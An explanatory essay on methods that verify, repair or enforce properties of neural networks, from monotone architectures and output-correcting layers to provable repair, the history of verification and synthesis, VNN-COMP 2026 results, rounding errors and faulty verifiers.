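The restriction on signs also excludes many networks that are monotone. In the one-weight network f(x) = ReLU(x) − w·ReLU(x − 0.5), the second unit's output weight is −w, so the restriction requires w ≤ 0, although f is non-decreasing for every w up to 1. Adding units does not always help. As *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) points out, a ReLU network with non-negative weights is convex, so its slope never decreases. With w = 1, f rises from 0 to 0.5 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. A convex function's value at x = 0.5 is at most the average of its values at 0 and 1. If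 a ReLU network with non-negative weights is within e of f at all three points, then 0.5 − e ≤ 0.25 + e, so e is at least 0.125, whatever the network's size.

S-shaped activation functions remove this limit. Hennie Daniels and Marina Velikova proved in 2010 that networks that use them and have non-negative weights can approximate any continuous non-decreasing function. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) shows that a depth of four is enough when the units switch abruptly from 0 to 1, but these networks can need far more units than networks that also allow negative weights. Networks with S-shaped functions are also harder to train, because the functions are almost flat for large inputs. According to *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025), badly chosen initial weights can therefore leave gradient descent with almost no slope to follow.

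That paper instead varies the side on which units become flat. The mirrored ReLU, −ReLU(−z), rises up to z = 0 and is flat afterwards. One such unit with input x − 0.5 reproduces the function above exactly, as 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − x), and its weight on x is positive. On real data the loss may be small anyway, as it was in the comparison by Liu and colleagues.

### Correcting each output

HardNet's final layer moves forbidden outputs into the allowed set. For the rule f(x) ≥ 0.1, it computes

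f(x) + ReLU(0.1 − f(x)).

With w = 2 and x = 0.95, the network's output is 0.05, so the layer adds 0.05 to reach the minimum of 0.1. At x = 0.7 the output is already 0.3, so the layer adds nothing. The final output is at least 0.1 whatever the value of w, so there is no need to search for violations.

Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, extend this to several outputs and several rules at once. The rules must have the form l ≤ Ay ≤ u, where y is the vector of outputs, and A, l and u may depend on the input. The layer computes

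y + A⁺[ReLU(l − Ay) − ReLU(Ay − u)].

The two ReLUs measure how far each entry of Ay lies below or above its limits. The pseudoinverse A⁺ spreads the correction over the outputs so that each entry of Ay changes by exactly the amount it is out of range. In the paper's example, the first output must be at least x times the second. For x = 1, the layer changes the outputs (3, 5) to (4, 4). The formula works only if all the rules can hold at once and the rows of A are linearly independent, so A can't have more rows than there are outputs.

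Min and Azizan also prove that the layer preserves expressive power. If ordinary networks can approximate every function in some class, networks with the layer can approximate every function in that class that obeys the rules. This holds because the layer can increase a network's distance from such a function only by a limited factor.

The layer is part of the network during training, so gradient descent takes its corrections into account. But the layer can also prevent training from fixing the network's mistakes. In the one-weight example, wherever the layer raises the output to 0.1, a small change in w doesn't change the final output, so those inputs contribute nothing to training.

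In one experiment, Min and Azizan trained networks on 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2 and tested them between −2 and 2, with rules that excluded certain outputs in each part of the range. The rules supplied information where there were no data. HardNet had a mean squared error of 0.16, compared with 1.85 for an ordinary network and 2.36 for one trained with a penalty. In another experiment, networks learned to solve optimisation problems with 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 inequalities. HardNet's solutions satisfied every constraint, and their average objective value was −14.10, close to the −14.28 of a conventional solver (lower is better). HardNet took about 7 milliseconds, compared with 1,182 for the solver.

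### Curved constraints

If the rule is not linear in the outputs, a single formula is usually not enough to enforce it. *ENFORCE* (Lastruccio and Schweidtmann, 2025) replaces the rule with a linear approximation near the current output, moves to the closest point that satisfies the approximation, and repeats. Suppose two outputs must lie on the circle y₁² + y₂² = 1 and the network predicts (2, 0). Successive corrections change y₁ to 1.25, 1.025 and then 1.0003, while y₂ stays at 0. ENFORCE handles inequalities by adding a variable to each one to turn it into an equation.

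This guarantee is weaker than HardNet's because the method reaches the allowed set only up to a chosen tolerance, and the proof requires the first prediction to be close enough. At (0, 0), for example, the linear approximation of the circle has no slope, so it gives no direction to move in. However, a program can always detect a failed correction by testing whether the final output satisfies the rule.

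In a test with 200 variables and 150 nonlinear equations, ENFORCE satisfied the equations to within the tolerance on all test problems. Its average objective value was within 6% of a conventional solver's, and it was about 25 times as fast. In Lastruccio and Schweidtmann's simulation of a chemical separation process, ENFORCE had the lowest prediction error among the methods that enforce the equations. An ordinary network had a lower error (7.6 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ for ENFORCE) but violated the equations slightly.

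### Why pairs of inputs are harder

Output correction works when the input alone determines which outputs are allowed. A rule that compares outputs at pairs of inputs, such as monotonicity, does not have this form. In the one-weight network with w = 2, the output at x = 1 is 0. Whether monotonicity allows this depends on the outputs at all smaller inputs, and a final layer that receives only f(1) has no access to f(0.5) = 0.5. It would have to search for the smaller input with the largest output. COMET does this with a solver, so it still needs a search for every prediction.

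### Runtime shields

A runtime shield applies the same idea to a controller. It checks each proposed action and replaces any that are unsafe. Some shields calculate which states the machine could reach and switch to a backup controller if any are unsafe. Others choose the safe action closest to the proposed one. Counter-Attack does something similar for classifiers, but it flags an input instead of replacing the output.

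To pick the closest safe action, a shield needs a rule about single actions, although safety concerns the whole future. Control engineers use a barrier function h, which is at least 0 only in safe states, and require

dh/dt ≥ −αh

for some positive number α. Suppose a robot is h metres from a wall and drives towards it at speed u. Then dh/dt = −u, so the rule is u ≤ αh. With α = 0.5 per second, the robot may drive at up to 2 metres per second when it is 4 metres away, and at 0.5 when it is 1 metre away. If the controller asks for 3 metres per second at a distance of 4 metres, the shield reduces this to 2. The distance can shrink ever more slowly, but it never reaches 0.

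When a machine's dynamics are known and its motion depends linearly on the action, such a rule is linear in the action, so HardNet can enforce it too. Min and Azizan tested this on a simulated vehicle that had to avoid two elliptical obstacles. The objective penalizes distance from the target and control effort.

| Controller | Cost | Largest violation | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller with shield | 948 | 0 | 579 ms |
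| Ordinary network | 422 | 157.6 | 0.2 ms |
| Network trained with penalty | 480 | 6.9 | 0.2 ms |
| HardNet | 519 | 0 | 2.7 ms |

Min and Azizan argue that shields often sacrifice performance because they separate enforcement from learning. The table only partly supports this, because the shielded controller was designed without regard to the obstacles and never trained to reduce the cost. The experiment did not include a trained network with a shield added afterwards. The penalty's result also looks worse than it was, because a controller can break the barrier rule without hitting an obstacle. In the run that Min and Azizan plot, the network trained with a penalty broke the rule but appears to have avoided the obstacles.

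### Repair as a linear program

In the one-weight network, a single linear program can find the smallest repair, w = 1.8. The program only needs to enforce the rule at the ends of the straight pieces, where the output is linear in w because w is in the last layer. Changing a weight in an earlier layer can also move the kinks, so the output is no longer linear in that weight.

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) removes this difficulty by using two copies of the network, which start with the same weights and so together behave like the original. The first copy determines which units are active, and its weights never change. The second copy computes the values, with its units switched on or off to match the first. If the repair changes only one layer of the second copy, the kinks stay where they are, and the output at any given input is a linear function of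 the changes.

Suppose the repair keeps w at 2 and instead changes the second unit from x − 0.5 to x − b. The first copy still activates this unit when x is above 0.5, so the output there is x − 2(x − b) = 2b − x, which is linear in b. The rule at x = 1 requires 2b − 1 ≥ 0.1, so the smallest change is to b = 0.55. The repaired function satisfies the rule, but it jumps from 0.5 to 0.6 at x = 0.5. An ordinary ReLU network can't have such a jump, so the repaired network needs its own software, and the repair has to check x = 0.5 from both sides.

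### From points to regions

For finitely many inputs, the program runs the first copy of the network once on each input and records the resulting linear inequalities. A linear-programming solver then finds the smallest change to the chosen layer that satisfies them, or proves that no change to that layer can. This takes polynomial time. The method also works for smooth activation functions, which it replaces with their tangent lines.

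Sotoudeh and Thakur used this on SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights, cut down to nine categories. Before the repair, it labelled 18.6% of 752 difficult photographs correctly; afterwards, it labelled all 752 correctly. The repair took eight and a half minutes and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning, which continues gradient descent on the difficult images, also corrected all the errors, but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by between 13 and 15 points. The repair's guarantee covers only these 752 images, not slightly different versions of them.

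A region contains infinitely many inputs, but it divides into pieces on which the network is linear, so the repair needs to consider only the corners of these pieces. The corners do not move, because the first copy is fixed.

The number of pieces limits this method. Sotoudeh and Thakur expect this number to grow like mⁿ for a network with m units and a region with n dimensions. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so mⁿ is 90,000 for two dimensions and about 2.4 trillion for five. For networks of this size, the available programs could list the pieces only for lines and two-dimensional regions.

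Guaranteeing a property only along lines in the input space is enough for some purposes. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a digit classifier on 100 lines, each running from a clear image to a foggy version of it, so that the classifier gave the right label at every amount of fog in between. Accuracy on other foggy images rose from 19.5% to 62.4%, and accuracy on clear images fell by 2.4 points. Fine-tuning with well-chosen settings raised accuracy on the foggy images to 79.5% and lowered accuracy on clear images by 3.2 points, but it gave no guarantee along the lines.

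To repair the ACAS Xu network with the fault that Reluplex had found, Sotoudeh and Thakur chose ten two-dimensional slices of the five-dimensional input region. The rule allows either of two pieces of advice, but a linear program can't express an either-or condition, so for each corner they required whichever of the two had the higher score. The repaired network satisfied the rule on all ten slices, and the repair took 21 seconds even though it involved more than 150,000 corners. The method of Goldberger and colleagues had handled only three points on the same network after running for days. But 290 of the 5,466 counterexamples outside the slices remained, so the repaired network still violated the rule in parts of the full region.

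### Keeping the original architecture

*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) does without the second copy, so the repaired network is an ordinary one. Its method, APRNN, changes the weights of one layer and the biases of that layer and the later ones. For each input under repair, added constraints keep every unit in its original state, active or inactive, which makes the output linear in the new weights and biases. Because of these constraints, the solver may miss a repair that would change some unit's state.

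APRNN can handle a region described by its corners. If each unit stays in the same state at all the corners, it stays in that state throughout the region, so the network is linear there and checking the corners is enough. In the one-weight network, this would mean moving the kink out of the interval from 0.2 to 1, so that the graph is a straight line there. A box with many inputs is also hard to handle because it has so many corners.

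### Putting the bounds into the program

Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, avoid listing either corners or pieces. Their tool, PREPARED, propagates bounds through the network as a verifier does, but treats the weights as unknowns. If an input z lies between 0 and 0.5 and has the unknown weight −w, any v that satisfies

v ≤ −w·0 and v ≤ −w·0.5

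is a lower bound on their product. Both inequalities are linear in w, so a linear program can choose w and v together.

In the one-weight network, the first unit is at least 0.2, so the program requires 0.2 + v ≥ 0.1. If only w may change, this gives w ≤ 0.2, the same limit that interval arithmetic gave in training. Solving one linear program both finds the repair and proves it correct, but it changes w by 1.8 when 0.2 would have been enough. When the bounds are too loose, the program may find no repair even though one exists.

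In later layers the bounds are unknown, and multiplying them by unknown weights would make the problem nonlinear. PREPARED therefore keeps those weights fixed and changes only the biases. It represents a ReLU's upper bound exactly and its lower bound by a line with a fixed slope.

Tao and Thakur compared PREPARED with two loops that alternated between an earlier editing method and a verifier. The tasks came from the 2022 neural network verification competition. Each task was to enforce either one violated property within ten minutes or all of a network's properties within an hour.

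| Method | One property | All properties |
|---|---|---|
| PREPARED | 423 of 423 | 62 of 66 |
| DL2 with verifier | 185 of 423 | 45 of 66 |
| APRNN with verifier | 117 of 423 | 48 of 66 |

This is direct evidence that a single calculation can outperform a loop. However, Tao and Thakur built both loops themselves, because no efficient method for the general problem existed. The counts also measure only whether the property was proved, not how well the edited networks still performed their tasks.

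The linear program needs to cover only the layers being edited, so its size depends on those layers and not on the whole network. This allowed Tao and Thakur to enforce local robustness around given inputs by editing TinyImageNet classifiers and versions of the language model BERT that classify text as positive or negative.

### Editing gradients

The largest models in this line of work appear in Tao and Thakur's *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (2025). Their tool, ProGrad, bounds how strongly each input affects the output. Like APRNN, it keeps the units' states fixed, so the slope at a given input is linear in the unknown weights. In the one-weight network, requiring a slope of at least 0 at x = 0.7 makes the whole function non-decreasing, but only because the graph has a single piece above 0.5. In a larger network, the slope could still be negative on other pieces.

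Tao and Thakur applied ProGrad to ResNet-152, an image classifier, and to the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3. For the language models, they constrained a measure of how much each word contributes to the result. In one example, a Llama 3 model had classified a positive sentence as negative. After the edit, each word's contribution was close to its contribution in a larger model that had classified the sentence correctly, and the edited model also classified it correctly. The guarantee covers the contributions only for the chosen sentences, not for paraphrases of them. Extending it from single inputs to regions remains future work.

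## Did verification have to come before enforcement?

Francobaldi argues that verification had to come first. An enforcement method searches for a network without counterexamples and has to check each candidate, so it solves verification problems repeatedly. He thinks this dependence helps explain why there is much less research on enforcement than on verification: "before starting to address enforcement problems, we firstly needed to develop powerful verifiers".

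His argument combines a logical, a practical and a historical claim. The logical claim is that enforcement contains verification, because anyone who says that a network has no counterexample must be able to show it. This is true by definition, but a proof on paper can show it without a program that can check any network. Such a proof can cover a whole family of networks at once, as it does for networks without negative weights. The practical claim is that a loop with hundreds of verifier calls is useful only if each call is fast. The historical claim is that researchers built good verifiers first and turned to enforcement afterwards. The practical and historical claims could each be false even though the logical one is true.

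### Programs and circuits

Computer scientists faced the problems of verifying and enforcing properties long before anyone tried to verify a neural network. Francobaldi traces verification back to a talk that Alan Turing gave in Cambridge on 24 June 1949. In *Checking a large routine*, Turing (1949) proved by hand that a program for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number.

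In 1957, the logician Alonzo Church posed two problems in a single paper about circuits whose output depends on past inputs as well as the current one. *From Church and Prior to PSL* (Vardi, 2008) restates them. The decision problem, which is verification, asks whether a given circuit obeys a given rule in every run. The synthesis problem asks for a circuit that always obeys a given rule, if one exists. Synthesis resembles enforcement, except that the rule describes everything the circuit has to do, so there is no separate training loss.

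Research on these two problems did not follow the order that Francobaldi describes. According to Vardi, synthesis remained a subject of research, while the decision problem received little attention until the early 1980s. One reason was that the decision problem was already solved in theory. Church had noticed that it reduces to a question about logical formulas, and Julius Richard Büchi found a procedure for answering that question in 1962. In general, practical tools could not be based on this procedure. Later work showed that the running time of any such procedure can grow faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

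Practical verification of this kind came with model checking, an automatic method for systems with finitely many states. E. Allen Emerson and Ed Clarke proposed it in a 1981 paper, according to the University of Texas' *Brief Biography* of Emerson. ETAPS's *Model Checking* gives the paper's title as *The Design and Synthesis of Synchronization Skeletons Using Temporal Logic*, which includes the word "synthesis" but not "verification".

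### When synthesis did wait for solvers

Some program synthesisers don't need a verifier. They turn a specification into a program step by step, using rewriting rules that preserve its meaning, so the result is correct by construction. But someone has to write these rules for each kind of program, and users have to understand them. StreamBit, one such synthesiser for programs that process streams of bits, was so hard to use that only one of its designers could write non-trivial inputs for it.

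In 2006, *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, by Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, replaced the rules with the counterexample-guided loop that network repair later adopted. The loop finds a candidate program and then checks it, using SAT solvers for both steps. These solvers decide whether a formula over true-or-false variables has a solution. The two steps together solve a problem that is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, like Marro and Lombardi's training problem. The loop can use a lot of memory, which Solar-Lezama and colleagues accept in order to exploit the efficient techniques in modern SAT solvers. Changing to a better solver brought at least a tenfold improvement on their hardest problems.

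Their timings show how much the loop depended on fast verification. In their largest test, they synthesised an optimised version of one round of the AES cipher, a standard encryption method. Checking candidates took 66 minutes and finding them took 13. If each check had been ten times as slow, the run would have taken about 11 hours.

In the smaller tests, however, finding candidates took longer than checking them in 17 of 26 cases. For a program that had to count the ones in a 16-bit number, the loop needed 21 rounds. The solver spent 1,017 seconds finding candidates and 2.3 seconds checking them, so a faster verifier would have saved almost no time. In a similar run, a hint about some of the missing numbers cut the total time from 1,594 to 22 seconds, although checking took just over five seconds both times. Even in these cases, the loop depended on mature solvers, because the same kind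 of solver found and checked the candidates.

### Neural networks year by year

The table lists some of the main verifiers for neural networks alongside methods that enforce properties or at least reduce violations.

| Year | Verification | Enforcement, repair and related training |
|---|---|---|
| 1993, 1997 | – | monotone networks by construction |
| 2010 | NeVer | NeVer |
| 2016–2017 | ILP, Reluplex, Ehlers's verifier, MIPVerify | – |
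| 2018 | AI2, DeepZ | Wong and Kolter's training method, interval training, DREN |
| 2019 | Marabou | ART, controllers by Chang and colleagues |
| 2020 | first VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for verifiers | CROWN-IBP, COMET, repair by Goldberger and colleagues |
| 2021 | α,β-CROWN | SpecRepair, NNrepair, linear-programming repair by Sotoudeh and Thakur |
| 2022 | CertiFair | CertiFair |
| 2024 | RaVeN and RACoon, for pairs of inputs | SMLE, HardNet, PREPARED |

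Many of these dates come from Francobaldi's survey. The dates for Ehlers's verifier and Marabou come from the bibliography of *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024). Differences of a year or two mean little, because papers often circulate before a conference publishes them. *DelBugV* (2023), a paper on debugging verifiers, dates the MIPVerify paper to 2017, while *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* (2023) dates it to 2019. The paper by Chang and colleagues appeared at a conference in 2019, but the online version dates from 2020.

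At first sight, the table supports Francobaldi. Except for NeVer, every loop in the table that alternates between a solver and a correction dates from 2019 or later, after a wave of new verifiers. Verification had also become much faster shortly before 2019. Reluplex was at least 150 times as fast as the general-purpose optimiser Gurobi on the five test queries that Gurobi could not answer in four hours.

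The history of NeVer fits the same account. Pulina and Tacchella published verification and repair together in 2010, so the idea of a loop came before powerful verifiers, but they could try it only on a very small network. The title of their 2012 paper, *Challenging SMT Solvers to Verify Neural Networks* (listed in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, 2022), suggests that they too saw the solvers as the obstacle. When Guidotti and colleagues presented NeVer 2.0 in 2020, they had kept the same repair mechanism but connected it to three newer verifiers, Marabou, ERAN and MIPVerify. As far as they knew, the leading tools of the time could only verify or analyse networks.

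The best evidence for the practical claim is an experiment in which Boetius and colleagues repaired ACAS Xu networks with a fast and a slow version of the same verifier. The repair loop ran out of time only with the slow version, so the verifier's speed can determine whether a loop is usable.

The verifier need not be designed for neural networks. Chang and colleagues trained controllers in a loop with dReal, a general-purpose solver for formulas about real numbers. The bottleneck can also be the search for new weights, which took so much computation that the method of Goldberger and colleagues timed out on ACAS Xu. That search uses a verifier, so a better verifier would help there too, much as better SAT solvers helped both halves of the synthesis loop.

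### Methods that did not wait

Francobaldi's survey contains many exceptions to the historical claim. He rates 13 enforcement methods as guaranteed. In seven of these, as he describes them, the network can be trained as usual without accounting for the property, because the architecture or a final correction of the output ensures that it holds. Designing such a method requires a mathematical argument about the property but no general verifier. The monotone networks of the 1990s are an early example, two decades older than Reluplex.

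For properties that compare several inputs, enforcement even came before verification in his survey. The earliest verifier he lists for them is CertiFair, which he also lists as an enforcement method. But he also includes DREN, a 2018 architecture that guarantees equivariance, meaning that transforming the input, for example by rotating an image, changes the output in a corresponding way. Equivariance compares two runs of the network, and DREN guaranteed it years before general verifiers for such properties appeared.

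Certified training doesn't fit the claim that verification had to come first, either. In 2018, Wong and Kolter introduced a bound and trained networks on it in the same paper, so verification and training advanced together. The interval method of the same year relied even less on earlier verifiers, since it uses only simple arithmetic. A more powerful verifier would not necessarily have helped, because training on tighter bounds often produced worse networks.

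How well verifiers work has also depended on how the networks were trained. Xiao and colleagues added a stability term to training that made verification much faster with the same verifier. Mao and colleagues' verifier settled far more cases for networks trained with intervals than for adversarially trained ones.

Guidotti and colleagues found a similar effect when they pruned networks by removing unimportant neurons. They trained two digit classifiers, with 112 and 224 hidden units. Before pruning, none of their three verifiers solved any test cases on either network. After pruning with the best of three settings, the verifiers solved between 14 and 20 cases for each network. The gains depended heavily on the setting, and the other two achieved almost nothing on the larger network. Some of the apparent progress in verifiers therefore comes from producing networks that they can handle.

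Francobaldi's claim holds well for methods that call a general verifier in a loop. The idea was available in 2010, but the loop became useful for networks such as ACAS Xu only after verifiers improved. The claim fails for networks that satisfy a property by construction and for layers that correct the output. In certified training, neither verification nor enforcement had to come first.

### Other reasons for a smaller literature

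Francobaldi calls the literature on enforcement much narrower than the literature on verification but gives no count, so it's unclear how much smaller it is. His tables list 25 enforcement methods and 21 verifiers (five of them attacks), but he chose these as representative examples, so the totals are weak evidence of the size of either field. The comparison also depends on what counts as enforcement. He includes adversarial training and other defences that only reduce violations, and the field would look much smaller without them.

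The timing of work on verification and enforcement may have a common cause. Neural networks returned to prominence in the early 2010s, and in 2013 researchers reported that tiny changes to an image could make a classifier change its label. Both developments gave people a reason to verify networks and to train more robust ones. Verification research was also quiet in the years after 2010, so the lull may reflect a lack of interest in the problem more than a lack of good verifiers.

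Verification is also easier for outsiders to take up. Anyone with a copy of a network and a property can run a verifier, and the result is a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. To enforce the property without ruining the network, a researcher also needs the training data or some other record of what the network should do. The training data for ACAS Xu are not public. Enforcement methods are also harder to compare, because one may prove more properties while another preserves more accuracy.

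The loss of accuracy may be the largest deterrent. Certified training can reduce an image classifier's ordinary accuracy by more than a third. Francobaldi notes that when exact enforcement is too hard, a method must either give up some of the guarantee or restrict what the network can express. He also observes that guarantees are usually essential when a property protects people's rights or safety, but often optional when it is meant to improve predictions. When the aim is better predictions, a method that only makes violations rare may be the better choice, however fast verifiers become.

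If slow verifiers were the main obstacle, research on guaranteed enforcement should grow as verifiers get faster. If the main obstacle is lost accuracy, most of the growth should come where a guarantee reduces accuracy only slightly, as with a monotonicity rule that agrees with the data.

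## How large can the network be, and what does the guarantee leave out?

The yearly competition VNN-COMP publicly measures how large a network verifiers can handle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 cases in the main track. A case is one network, one property and a time limit, which averaged 141 seconds. Each tool ran on a single rented computer, usually with one graphics processor. The main track had 24 sets of cases, up from the 16 reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

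The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182, so it settled 94% of them. However, that figure includes 1,080 cases on sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters, all of which it settled. It settled 91% of the rest. The table gives its results on seven of the sets.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
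|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
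| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Three tools settled every ACAS Xu case within 116 seconds. In the original experiments some of these cases took days, and others never finished.

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier, but some of them allow changes to only a single pixel, which probably leaves most units stable. Only the two best tools proved any properties of a much smaller network, which has 275 parameters and combines a drone's controller with a Lyapunov function. In the traffic-sign networks, nearly all the weights are restricted to 1 and −1, and no tool proved any of the properties.

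The percentages also depend on who chose the cases. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 sets. In three of them it left out images that a simple bound could handle, which makes those sets harder than a random sample. Across the whole main track, a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple settled 46% of the cases. It runs a gradient attack and then computes bounds without splitting any ReLUs.

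Slow verification now limits certified training. For one of the new sets, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. For one CIFAR-10 network, the verifier certified 66.0% of images and ran out of time on 6.6%, so the network is correct and robust on between 66.0% and 72.6% of them. For a wider version, it certified 60.3% and ran out of time on 14.3%, which gives a range of 60.3% to 74.6%. Because the ranges overlap, these figures don't show which network is more robust.

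### The largest networks with an enforced property

How large a network enforcement has handled depends on which inputs the guarantee covers. If a rule must hold throughout a region with several dimensions, the usual test is still an ACAS Xu network with 13,000 parameters. Hu and colleagues trained classifiers with up to two billion weights, but each certificate covers only small changes to one image. Tao and Thakur edited Llama 3 models so that a guarantee holds for chosen sentences, but not for similar ones. Methods that build the property into the architecture avoid this trade-off between size and coverage, since a network without negative weights, for example, is monotone whatever its size.

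Controllers whose rules must hold in every state are smaller still. One competition set, cersyve, contains 12 networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six state variables. Each network combines a controller, the equations of motion and a safety certificate. Each control task has one certificate from before fine-tuning and one from after. The best tools proved six networks safe and found counterexamples for the other six. We would expect this result if fine-tuning had enforced the rule in every task, but the published totals don't show which networks were proved safe.

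### Language models

One set of cases concerns language, and its designers had to simplify the problem greatly. They started from sentences such as a user asking whether the chatbot is a robot. For each sentence, they generated variants with typing errors, changed words or, using the language model Vicuna, different phrasing. Another model, Sentence-BERT, turned each variant into a vector, which the final classifiers receive as 30 numbers. The designers then drew the smallest box around the vectors of all the variants. The property requires a small classifier to give every point in the box the same, correct label.

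This property held for 418 boxes and failed for 662, although the designers had used adversarial training on boxes of this kind.

A proof here covers the small classifier but not Sentence-BERT. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The box may also contain many points that no sentence maps to, so a counterexample can be harmless.

Tao and Thakur enforce properties of larger language models (BERT, Llama 3 and Qwen 3), but their guarantees hold only at or around chosen inputs. People usually want a guarantee that a chatbot will never give a certain kind of answer, whatever the prompt, and these guarantees don't provide that.

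Architecture is an obstacle as well as size. Language models are transformers, which multiply computed values together, so fixing the state of every ReLU does not make them linear. The small vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component with a simpler one to make verification easier. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 cases unsolved. In 2026 Hai Duong and colleagues proposed ZonoGPT as a step towards verifying large GPT models.

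### Rounding

Most proofs are about networks that compute with real numbers, but hardware rounds the results, which can change whether a property holds. For example, take the one-weight network f(x) = ReLU(x) − w·ReLU(x − 0.5) with w = 1.8. In real arithmetic, its output at x = 1 is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the property f(x) ≥ 0.1 holds there. A computer using 64-bit numbers stores 0.9 as a slightly larger number and gets 0.09999999999999998, which violates the property. The 32-bit numbers common in machine learning give 0.10000002, which satisfies it, because 0.9 is rounded down instead.

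A shortfall this small is harmless by itself, but errors can build up over many layers, and a tiny difference can change a label when two scores are almost equal. The result also depends on the order of operations. In 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 or 0.6, depending on which two numbers the computer adds first. Two machines can therefore get different outputs from the same network and input.

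Enforcement is especially vulnerable to this problem because the smallest repair often leaves the output for the worst input exactly on the limit, as it does here. A safety margin helps if it is larger than the accumulated rounding error. With w = 1.79, the lowest output is 0.105, and neither number format causes a violation.

Rounding also made the competition hard to judge. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the rules of a case within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, an input reported as a counterexample had to satisfy the input condition exactly, and the organisers ran the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output violated the property only when they allowed a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that reported it kept its points, but the result did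 not count against tools that had claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because their reference run also rounds its results.

A verifier can allow for its own rounding by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. PyRAT's developers say it remains sound under rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. But the deployed network also rounds, in a way that depends on the chip and the software, and the proof has to allow for that separately.

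The verified network may differ from the deployed one in other ways. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that verifiers check a translation of the network into a common file format, ONNX, and that the ONNX documentation doesn't define every operation precisely. For example, it describes convolution, the basic operation of most image classifiers, in one sentence with no formula. So somebody has to make sure that the translated network computes the same function as the original program.

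### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers, like other programs, can have bugs. For most of the competition's cases, the right answer isn't known in advance, so a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong result and awards 10 for a correct one, but the penalty deters only errors that someone can detect.

One entrant, SobolBox, samples many inputs, searches for the extremes of the output, and declares the property true if the extremes it finds satisfy it. Its own description calls these verdicts unsound. The organisers nevertheless counted 204 of them as correct, including 115 for ACAS Xu. Most of them probably were correct, although SobolBox had not proved any of them.

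Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 cases with small vision transformers, 77 more than the winner. The proofs may all be correct, but the designers of this set had removed nearly every case in which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the set may not expose an unsound verifier.

Two other sets are meant to catch such errors. Edoardo Manino built 100 networks from logical formulas whose solutions he knew, much like the networks in the hardness proofs for verification. SoundnessBench, which draws on 2024 work by Xingjian Zhou and colleagues, has 60 cases, some with counterexamples that its designers hid from gradient attacks. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, Vibecheck found 39, and no other tool found more than 14. SuperSimple, which relies on a gradient attack, found none. So when counterexamples may be deliberately hidden, a falsifier's failure to find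 one is weak evidence that none exists.

On SoundnessBench, the organisers penalised NeuralSAT for eight results and α,β-CROWN for one. Across the main track, eight of the 13 tools received penalties. Penalties also cover missing or invalid counterexamples, so these figures overstate the number of false proofs. Agate received 955 penalties, which its author blames on a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples.

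Vibecheck received no penalties, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. This is a good record, but it doesn't prove that the program is sound on other cases.

A proof-producing verifier reduces the need to trust the program. It writes down its argument so that a much simpler program can check it. For the one-weight network with w = 1.8, the written proof could consist of two cases:

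- If x ≤ 0.5, then f(x) = x, and x ≥ 0.2 gives f(x) ≥ 0.2.
- If x ≥ 0.5, then f(x) = 0.9 − 0.8x, and x ≤ 1 gives f(x) ≥ 0.1.

The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover all inputs and that the arithmetic is right. It can use exact fractions, so the verifier's rounding errors no longer matter. The proof may be very long for a large network, since the verifier may have split the problem into many cases. Ladner and colleagues name compulsory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Even with proofs, people would have to trust the checker, the network file and the statement of the property.

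### Faulty verifiers in a loop

An enforcement loop probably makes a verifier's errors more dangerous, because the loop keeps changing the network until the verifier accepts it. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts one in 100 networks that violate the property. If an engineer checks a single faulty network, the chance of a false proof is 1%. If a loop submits up to 100 faulty networks in turn and stops at the first one the verifier accepts, the chance that it returns a faulty network is 63%, assuming the errors are independent.

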